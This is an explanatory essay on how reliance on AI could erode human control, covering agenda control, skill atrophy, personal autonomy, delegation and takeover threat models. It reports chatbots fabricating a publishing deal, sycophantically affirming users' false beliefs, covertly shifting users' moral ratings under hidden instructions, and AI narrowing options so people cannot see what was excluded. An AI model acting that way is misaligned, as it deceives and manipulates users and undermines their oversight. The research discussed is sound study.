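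The coalitions are different when counted over all 100 sites. No group of directors can choose a site that the system left out, so every coalition that can settle on a particular site must include the system. Whether people can decide alone therefore depends on which list of options one starts from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know about the options AI had excluded.

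An agenda can decide the result even if nobody hides anything. Suppose three partners in a firm rank the cities of Lyon, Porto and Turin like this:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lyon | Porto | Turin |
| Ben | Porto | Turin | Lyon |
| Clara | Turin | Lyon | Porto |

Two of the three partners prefer Lyon to Porto, two prefer Porto to Turin, and two prefer Turin to Lyon. The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. If the partners first vote between Porto and Turin, and then put the winner against Lyon, Lyon wins. If they start with Lyon and Porto, Turin wins. If they start with Lyon and Turin, Porto wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can pick any of the three cities, although all three partners see every option and vote as they please.

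Not every shortlist is a loss of control. Civil servants and consultants have always narrowed down options for busy people. A system that ranked the sites by the board's own criteria would put the directors' favourite on the shortlist and save months of work. The directors keep most of their control if they choose the criteria and can see the sites left off it when they want to.

They could also test the shortlist by asking to see ten randomly chosen rejected sites. If the system had chosen its three sites no better than chance, the directors would prefer at least one of those ten to every site on the shortlist about 77% of the time. If the shortlist contained their three favourites, they would never prefer a rejected site.

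### Rule by machines, or only by fewer people?

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which the same minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it can stop or replace its decisions. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux described this as a state in which AIs are in control.

Under the definition alone, the end state could be entirely human. For example, three generals who decide everything in a country by unanimous agreement are also a single minimal coalition. The philosopher Allan Gibbard called such a group an oligarchy, meaning that its members always get their way when they agree and each can block the others. A dictatorship is an oligarchy of one.

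Machines could also rule without reaching the end state. If five AI systems held all the seats on the board and often disagreed, there would still be ten minimal coalitions, and power would look as widely spread as it did among five people. The end state therefore measures how concentrated power is. Telling whether people or machines hold it requires looking at who is in the coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track this, but their end state doesn't take it into account.

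Mathematics gives another reason not to read too much into the end state. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, any method of combining people's rankings must let one person dictate the result if it meets a few modest conditions: it must work for any set of preferences, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare each pair of options without regard to the others. Majority voting avoids this only because its rankings can be circular, as they were with the three cities. A single ruler's choices can be perfectly consistent, so a very coherent set of policies is not necessarily a sign that a society is governing itself well.

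*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) treats concentrated power and machine rule as two forms of the same problem. A few companies and models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, which could give power to small groups of people or take it away from people altogether. The paper argues that power concentrated in AI could be worse than other concentrations of power, because voters can remove a reckless president and usually have a better idea of what a president did, and why, than they would with an AI.

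Rule by a few people using AI could lead to a society that is no longer human-run. A small group that uses AI to govern without officials or soldiers needs fewer people's agreement, and may then come to depend on the AI for its information and options. Until that happens, a dictatorship is human-run in the sense that a person decides its course. That would be little comfort to the people living under it, and most people who worry about losing control to AI presumably want more than for some person to be in charge.

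### When people can no longer go back

A society can lose the means to regain control before it loses control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one number, from 0 to 1, for how much influence people have at a given time, and another for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under foreign occupation may have very little influence but a good chance of getting it back. It may be in much less danger than a country whose parliament still decides everything but which is losing the ability to carry out its decisions without AI.

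Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be permanent. AIs that were in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly and complicated. Only the first reason requires AIs to hold formal power, so the other two could make the end state permanent even in a society where people still cast every vote.

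Suppose a country's tax office has relied on AI for thirty years. The experienced assessors have retired, the colleges have stopped teaching the subject, and the rules exist only as billions of numbers inside a model, with no manual. Parliament can legally vote to return the work to people at any time, but if it did, nobody would know how to assess a tax return.

How long the country would need to recover depends partly on whether any experts are left. Suppose it needs 10,000 assessors and each one can train five others in two years. Starting with 100 experts, it would have enough after six years, and starting with ten, after eight. With none, people would have to work everything out again or learn it from the AI. In this example, losing 90 of the last 100 experts adds two years to the recovery, and losing the final ten could add far more. Keeping a few people in practice may therefore be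 a useful precaution that takes little effort, although it would not help with a system the country couldn't do without for even a week.

Park and colleagues build a similar idea into a mathematical model. H is people's skill and D is the share of tasks they delegate, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time at the rate

α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The α term represents learning, which needs both practice and some existing skill, and the β term represents forgetting. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating, so in the model skill can collapse quite suddenly. If AI is less than 80% as capable as an expert, people keep more than 80% of full skill in the long run. At 90% they keep about 16%, and at 95% less than 5%. Park and colleagues put the critical level of AI capability at about 85%, and conclude that once skill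 is close to zero, even removing the AI would not restore it.

The equation supports a milder conclusion, that people could recover the lost skill, though it could take a very long time. If they stopped delegating completely, D would be zero and they would relearn slowly at first, then faster. Going from no skill to half of full skill would take about twice as long as going from half to 90%. It would be hard to avoid delegating for all that time while a cheaper and better machine was available.

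The numbers also rest on thin evidence. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each profession from a single result, in one case the disputed Polish study of colonoscopy. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test of situational awareness as a 38% loss of skill. By their own measure, which is based on exams and programming tests, AI passed the critical level in March 2023 with GPT-4. The pilots' results are still worrying because they suggest that people can lose the less visible part of a skill first. The pilots had kept their ability to steer by hand much better than their ability to track what the aircraft was doing, so they could still have switched off the autopilot without being ready to take over.

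Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, so the best evidence comes from attempts to reverse one. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. It later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again, as Chin and colleagues recount. This was possible because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. If every company had made the same choice twenty years earlier, Klarna might have found nobody to hire.

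After members of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, some senators proposed restoring the Roman republic. The Senate still met and the consuls still held office, so they had a better legal claim to govern than anyone else. But the guard wanted an emperor and had already chosen Caligula's uncle Claudius, and the Senate gave in within about two days. Hardly anyone alive could remember the republic, and the senators had no army.

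## When does a person who relies on AI stop directing their own life?

A person can keep formal control of their life after losing real control of it, much as Roman senators kept their titles after they had lost their power. For example, someone might sign every letter and confirm every purchase while an AI assistant decides what the letters say and what the household buys.

It is harder to tell who is in charge of a person than who is in charge of a country. If an army dictates to a president, an observer can tell the two apart. But when a person governs themselves, the ruler and the ruled are the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, so it is unclear which of the person's motives count as outside forces.

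Philosophers call self-direction personal autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulation. Most accounts require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, meaning that the motives belong to the person. The standard can't be too high, because everybody picks up wishes from parents, friends and advertisements. A test that most adults would fail even without using a computer can't show what AI has taken from them. People can also lose control of one part of their lives and keep control of the rest, as many smokers do.

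### Wanting to want it

In the 1970s the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a choice is a person's own if, on reflection, they endorse the desire behind it. Suppose two smokers each light a cigarette. One wishes the craving would go away, while the other has thought about it and is happy to smoke. On this view the contented smoker acts autonomously and the reluctant one does not, even if neither could have resisted. Frankfurt called the wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition.

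The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that the account protects people from well-meaning interference with choices that fit their values, whatever others think of those choices. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously choose to live by another person's orders. So people who, after thinking about it, want an AI system to plan their weekends still direct their own lives.

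But a person's endorsement of a desire may itself be the result of influence. A hypnotist who can implant a desire can also implant the wish to have it. Asking whether the person endorses their endorsement raises the same problem again. Frankfurt replied that this questioning ends when somebody commits wholeheartedly and sees no reason to deliberate further, but a skilful manipulator would try to produce that state.

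Chatbots let researchers test this. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot that posed as a neutral ethics coach. The chatbot had hidden instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down, and to make the new rating "more justified and more reflective". Anyone it persuaded would have reasons for the new view and might sincerely endorse it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) notes that moral judgments depend heavily on intuition and that people tend to distrust machines on moral questions, so one might have expected people to resist.

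### How the wish arose

The philosopher John Christman answered the hypnotist problem by looking at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to the process. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection on the process is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

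By this test, someone who learned what the ethics coach had been doing and objected to it would have grounds to disown the new rating. The test works less well when people like the result but resent the method. A child whose parents forced her to practise the piano may grow up to love playing it, and few would say that this love was not her own.

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman thinks that a desire's origins don't matter, and that it becomes a person's own when they deliberately decide it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* objects that requiring either a proper origin or a deliberate decision asks too much, because many desires that are plainly our own have neither. For example, few people ever decided to like their friends.

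Other accounts concentrate on whether a person could still change their mind for a good reason. An education that left somebody unable to question their own attitudes would in effect put them under the control of their teachers, however content they were. (Some philosophers go further and hold that no one governs themselves if earlier causes fully determine what they do, in which case AI makes no special difference.)

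How a person came to live as they do matters most when someone has secretly steered them, but much of the change brought by AI may involve no such steering. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. People opt for it when they face the choice as their own, convert when something overwhelms their judgment, and drift when habit or circumstance carries them along. Either drifting or opting may lead to a good life or a bad one. For a person who has drifted into relying on AI, whether they can reconsider seems a better test of whether they still direct their own life than how the habit began, because there may have been no particular moment at which they could have resisted.

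### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own lives. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, whose product they were studying, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that, in a given situation, their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. The accompanying example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't their own view. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't reflect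 their position because they are short of time.

A person can have authentic values and still be misled by false beliefs. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts and showed it to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot praised his poems, told him it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place where he could sign the contract, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. He did want to publish his poems, but he was acting on a deal the chatbot had made up.

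Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings mostly measure potential rather than actual distortion because transcripts rarely show what a person truly values. The stronger model also checked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret.

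| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Signs of value judgments actually distorted | None found |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in health and wellness | About 5% |
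| The same, in software development | Below 1% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer still, but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. These rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

Claude seldom made up the false beliefs. Usually the user brought a suspicion or a hope, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In some conversations, it agreed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. When Claude made value judgments, people had typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they accepted its judgment.

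When people let AI direct their actions, they were mostly following scripts it had written for them. Some users asked for every line of a romantic exchange, over 50 to 100 or more rounds, and got the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. A few came back upset after sending such messages, saying "It wasn't me," according to one summary. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly showed no regret, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

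To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. It rose partly because more people were discussing personal matters, but the rates also went up within those topics.

The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 monthly ratings are for worrying conversations and 400 are complaints about code that doesn't run. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the trend to any one cause.

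Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a person had acted against their values, but they stayed above average when the person had come to believe something false. So ratings are a poor way to detect problems that the person hasn't noticed.

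This matters because AI companies use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means such training can't be relied on to fix the problem.

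The study can't link conversations from the same person. By its rate, about 1,140 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, but these could have come from 1,140 people or from about 100 people with about eleven each. Somebody who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell Claude, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are also approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level difference can mean confusing a moderate case with a severe one. People who use other chatbots may also behave differently.

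### Giving up a skill, or the last word

In the view of Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Few people can now navigate by the stars, but this doesn't disempower them, because satellite navigation gets them where they want to go. By the same reasoning, forgetting how to work out a tip is harmless, but forgetting how to tell whether a friend is hurt might be disempowering.

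Deferring to someone need not be disempowering. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and some adults happily let a partner take the lead. A doctor is well placed to disempower a patient, since the doctor controls both the prescription and most of the information. Whether this happens depends on whether the doctor serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them, and medicine has developed training and ethical rules to make that more likely.

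This sensibly corrects the idea that a self-directed person must do everything alone. But it makes empowerment depend on how things turn out, which seems to give too little weight to what could happen later. Someone whose assistant has always matched their values counts as fully empowered, even if they would be helpless once a new owner changed it. As with a country, a person can direct their life now without being able to take back control later.

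### How readily people follow AI advice

Many people act on what AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice. They reported this two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, and the rate was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice did not improve their well-being.

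A person can follow advice and still be in control of their life. People often ask friends what to do and then do it. It would be more worrying if they followed bad advice as readily as good advice.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor and could change their answers. Some had an AI advisor that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up trusting the good advisor 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without this feedback, the bad advisor persuaded them 48% of the time, and the good one persuaded them no more often.

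People trusted the AI at first and became warier only when they saw it fail. They also trusted AI advisors 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. The most successful advisors tended to flatter.

People can easily get feedback on an AI's answer to a physics question, but someone who leaves a job or a marriage on an assistant's advice may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, and will never see how the alternative would have gone. People therefore have the least chance to learn how far to trust AI on the decisions that shape their lives.

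People may also fail to notice when an assistant changes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant, and in the last round the researchers silently replaced it with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% when participants answered without watching the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed. For long videos, participants gave 60% of their answers in that round without watching the relevant part.

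Other results are less alarming. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 people an AI recommendation on how to invest a pension. Those who started one unit further from the recommended portfolio than others still finished about 0.93 units further from it, a gap that would have been zero if everyone had adopted the recommendation. Adding a written rationale made no detectable difference. Marcoccia and colleagues' results also suggest that AI reduces people's willingness, rather than their ability, to use their own judgment, since paying them for accuracy partly restored their use of it.

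Longer trials have begun to test the effects of regular use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a Google DeepMind model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some of them, the model remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a long personal survey. How close, competent and useful they found it depended more on repeated exposure than on this personal knowledge. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel like more work and less satisfying. People who find their friends tiring compared with a chatbot may see them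 less, which leaves fewer people to tell them when the chatbot is wrong.

### Could an assistant be part of its user?

All of this assumes that the assistant is separate from the person. If it were part of the person's mind, relying on it would be no more a loss of control than relying on memory.

"The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that parts of a mind can lie outside the body. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They argue that if a process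 would count as thinking when it happens in the head, it should also count when it runs partly through a notebook.

Clark and Chalmers count only some objects as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he has it with him constantly, can find things in it easily and trusts it without a second thought. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it at some point, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that an object doesn't become part of a mind, however closely the two are connected.

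An assistant on a phone can easily be always available, easy to use and trusted. It is less likely to meet the last condition, because it produces sentences that its user has never thought or accepted. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a company trained the assistant, mostly on other people's words, and can change it overnight. If the notebook's manufacturer could alter the entries, Otto might follow a wrong address without doubting it.

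An assistant that someone else owns may still count as part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a spouse, or a waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes, might hold some of a person's beliefs, though nobody owns either of them. But even if an assistant is part of its user's mind, the user may not be the one directing that mind, since a desire that a hypnotist implants is also inside the person's head. Interference also looks worse on this view, because a company that retrained the assistant would be changing part of somebody's mind without asking.

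Relying on AI might also change what a person wants. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) points out that behaviour shapes preferences as well as following from them. Someone whose assistant always books quiet restaurants may come to prefer them.

### The same person, a conscious person, a person in charge

Two famous thought experiments take replacement much further, by replacing parts of the person. They address different questions, so they don't show what gradual reliance on AI might do.

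In 1995, Chalmers published the argument from fading qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behavior never changes. If the final, all-silicon brain had no experiences, then either experience vanished with one particular chip, which seems arbitrary, or it faded gradually. In the second case, the person would at some point see a faint pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the experiences would remain.

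The argument is meant to show that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Sceptics answer that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients who go blind after brain damage insist they can see. Chalmers can reply that those patients' reasoning is impaired, while the person with the chips reasons perfectly well. Others doubt that a chip could ever do everything a neuron does.

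These chips do what the neurons would have done, but an AI assistant may write a colder or kinder letter than its user would have written.

In the best known of Derek Parfit's spectrum cases about personal identity, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), surgeons can replace any proportion of a person's cells with cells that make them more like Greta Garbo, in both body and mind. The original person clearly survives if no cells are replaced, but if all of them are, that person is gone and a copy of Garbo exists. As in the sorites paradox, it is hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in the middle make the whole difference. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases "Will it still be me?" may have no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. He thought this mattered less than people suppose, because what we should care about is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, which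 comes in degrees.

Some philosophers reject this because they believe in a soul, or some other fact about identity that must be either present or absent. Others think a person is a living organism, which can survive any change of character.

Identity, consciousness and direction can come apart:

| Case | Is it the same person? | Are they conscious? | Who directs them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant smoker | Yes | Yes | Partly the craving |
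| Someone with chips that copy their neurons | Disputed | Yes, if Chalmers is right | The person, as before |
| Someone with chips that the maker can reprogram | Disputed | Yes, if Chalmers is right | Possibly the maker |
| Someone in the middle of Parfit's spectrum | No definite answer, on Parfit's view | Yes | Whoever wakes up |
| Someone who lets an assistant decide everything | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the assistant |

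Sharma and colleagues mention an extreme in which people who make inauthentic judgments and take inauthentic actions become "substrates" through which AI lives. These people would still be awake and have their own names, bodies and memories. Parfit's view might apply if their characters changed enough over the years, but people also change a great deal through marriage, religion and war, and this change would differ from those in who had directed it.

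### Approved unread

In a hypothetical case, Marta manages a small hotel, has two young children and uses an AI assistant to draft her messages. At first she edits the drafts. After a year she has stopped reading them and taps "send all" twice a day. The assistant then starts to plan her week, savings and holidays, and she approves these plans without reading them too. Eventually it also decides moral questions for her, such as whether to report a colleague who has padded his expenses, or whether to lend her brother money for the third time.

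The messages alone are not so unusual, since executives have long had secretaries write letters for them. Marta can't endorse a message she hasn't seen, but she can endorse the arrangement. That may be enough, on Frankfurt's account, to make the delegation her own choice, but it is not enough to make each message hers. As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, having the final choice over whether to use an AI's draft does not by itself establish control over what the draft does. Everyone who receives a message from Marta will also hold her to its contents.

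By Sharma and colleagues' definition, she loses nothing if the messages say what she would want to say. If the assistant sends 40 a day and 2% misrepresent her, that is about 290 a year, and she doesn't know which ones. She could estimate the error rate by reading ten messages at random each week. If 7% were wrong, the chance of her finding no mistakes in a month would be about one in 18.

It matters whether Marta's plans would change if her wishes did. Suppose she starts wanting to work less and see more of her children. If she tells the assistant and it rearranges her week, she is still in charge, like a taxi passenger who names the destination. But if it infers her wishes from her messages and calendar, which are mostly its own work, it may never learn that they have changed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate could pursue a person's stated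 objective while gradually making them less able to revise it.

Christman would ask how Marta came to rely on the AI so heavily, and whether she would have objected had she watched the habit form. She might not have, since she was exhausted and the drafts were good, and in that case her reliance passes the test. It would fail if the company had made drafts tedious to read so that customers would stop reading them, because she would probably object to that. Valdman's account is stricter. Marta drifted into the arrangement and never decided that it was worth keeping, so it isn't yet her own, though it could become hers if she thought it over one evening and decided to carry on.

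The moral judgments are different, because approving them unread leaves Marta with no judgment of her own. When her brother asks for money, the assistant weighs his debts against her savings, decides that she should refuse and drafts a gentle letter, which she sends unread by tapping "send all". If a priest or a friend had advised her to refuse, she would at least have heard the advice and could have felt that it was wrong. The extended mind argument doesn't make the judgment hers either. Otto reads his notebook and believes what he reads, but Marta never reads the letter, so nothing in it becomes part of what she thinks about her brother.

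Her best defence is that she has made one judgment that covers the rest, which is that the assistant is wiser than she is. It may be, since it doesn't get tired or hold grudges, and it may treat her brother more fairly than she would. She would still fall short on accounts that require people to respond to reasons, because the assistant responds to them for her. Her one judgment also gets less reliable every month, since she never sees the results that might change her mind.

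The definition that Sharma and colleagues use is also hard to apply here. It compares a person's judgments with their values, which works while Marta has firm views about what she owes her family. If she goes long enough without forming such views, there may be little left to compare the assistant's verdicts with, and a researcher who read all her conversations might find no sign of regret.

Marta can let an AI handle her messages and plans and still direct her life, as long as she has some idea of what the messages say and the plans change when she does. Once she approves its moral judgments without reading them, the parts of her life they govern no longer depend on what she thinks, even though she is the same conscious person and nobody has forced or deceived her. She could start to regain control of those parts by reading the next letter before it goes out, although by then her brother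 may have many letters from her that she has never seen.

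## Which decisions should people keep, and could they afford to keep them?

If Marta's assistant is wiser than she is, letting it decide might be better for her brother. When a machine makes better decisions than a person, keeping the person in charge does harm, often to somebody else. When a judge wrongly denies bail, for example, the defendant stays in jail.

### The case for handing decisions over

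Bail is one of the few areas in which researchers have compared people and machines in detail. An American judge has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss the court date or commit a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, much of which is unflattering to judges. In one British experiment, a rule that used only two factors best matched the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many more.

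They also describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a machine-learning system that ranked the defendants instead. It could have cut either crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities.

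Other tools do worse. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple score that many American courts use, was harsher about cash bail than judges needed to be. A later analysis of Kleinberg's data found that a machine made better decisions than judges in the kinds of case where judges make systematic mistakes, but that the results were mixed when it decided every case. So the evidence is stronger for handing some bail decisions to a machine than for replacing judges.

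Delegation also saves time, and people already delegate a lot. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) points out that most parents care about their children's education but never read the assigned textbooks, and that people who care about justice rarely know what cases their local court is hearing. They leave these things to institutions. Markets set the price of bread without a vote, and few people feel oppressed by this.

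Many people seem ready to give AI more power. In surveys for the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. In the poll behind Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*, 35% of likely American voters under 40 would let an AI system control the world's largest militaries if the purpose was to reduce deaths from war.

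In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should go to AI systems once they are well tested and have the right values. These systems should keep thinking about ethics and change their values as they learn, in the blogger's view. This is appealing because a machine that permanently enforced the moral views of 1700 would have defended slavery. The online discussion of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* includes the question of why anyone would bind a benevolent superintelligence with laws at all. Laws exist largely because people can't fully trust their rulers, and fixed rules sometimes give results that everybody regrets.

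One reader of Forethought's newsletter replied to Bentham's Bulldog that most people have almost no political power today and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor. The reader's main objection was that it is hard to verify that a system has the right values and will keep them forever.

A few people would accept AI as humanity's replacement. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over from them. *Should The Future Be Human?* sets conditions for accepting such a successor, including that it is conscious and consists of distinct individuals. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas spread partly because they make the prospect of being replaced less distressing. Even if that is true, the ideas could still be right.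 A more basic problem is that a worthy successor might not decide well for people. Its supporters value it for its own qualities, so their argument gives the people it would replace no reason to agree.

### Would a better decision-maker settle the matter?

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues roughly as follows:

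1. A legitimate public decision process must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The warehouse wastes less, but no worker can find anything without the software's directions. Workers know what the system is for, and that may be enough in a warehouse. Danaher thinks it isn't enough for a government that can fine or imprison people, because citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision.

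This argument is about how a government decides, so it still applies if the machine decides better. But Danaher accepts that results matter too, and doubts that resisting algorithms altogether would be right. If a machine could cut the number of people in jail by 40% without increasing crime, the people it would free would probably not care much about being able to follow the judge's reasoning.

People would care about being able to appeal. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that due process often entitles people to a review by an impartial decision-maker, which is difficult if nobody understands how the algorithm works. A person with the power to overrule the algorithm can also correct errors in its data, since even a system that is right far more often than any judge may have the wrong criminal record for one defendant.

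A superintelligent ruler could try to meet Danaher's demand by explaining itself in simple language. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the philosopher John Rawls's principle that political power must be justified in terms all reasonable citizens can accept. Opaque reasoning fails this test. A simple explanation might pass, but citizens would have trouble telling whether it gave the real reason or just a persuasive one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that people normally attach conditions when they defer to experts, and asks who would feel qualified to resist a judgment everyone considered superintelligent.

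Many people fear that algorithmic government threatens freedom, but Danaher (2020), in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, observes that they have struggled to say how. One answer is domination, which means living under a power that one cannot check. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only for as long as the master chooses. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates this objection from objections about bad results, because domination would be wrong even if the results were excellent. Improving the machine would therefore not end the domination. But people who can dismiss the machine are not dominated by it, so this argument applies only to permanent delegation.

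In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Lazar and Cuéllar name three parts of democracy that lose their worth if people outsource them: setting the agenda, forming a common will, and making the final choice. They argue that citizens who work out an agenda together may come to take each other's interests seriously, whereas a machine that calculated the ideal compromise would leave them as they were. They say the final choice needs a simple and open procedure so that the losing side can see what happened and accept the result.

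A machine that predicted every vote perfectly could appoint the same government as an election would, without anyone having to vote. Most people would probably still object, partly because they couldn't check the result and partly because nobody would have chosen the government.

The claim is convincing for questions on which citizens want different things, such as whether to allow assisted dying, but much less so for technical questions, such as how thick a bridge's cables should be. Real democracies also fall well short of this ideal. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 48.7% of people said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. Those people may lose less from outsourcing decisions than the theory implies.

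In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue on more practical grounds that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with an agent's autonomy. They describe five levels. At the lowest, the AI model has no influence on what the software does next, and at the highest, an agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people have set. They oppose developing agents at the highest level. They recall that in 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

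They see no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they acknowledge that some advantages, such as how much an agent can help its user, also grow with autonomy. This argument is mostly about mistakes, so better machines weaken it more than they weaken the others. A good enough warning system would have compared the sources itself. But nobody can be sure a system is good enough until it has handled very rare events, and if it fails with nuclear missiles, there may be no second attempt.

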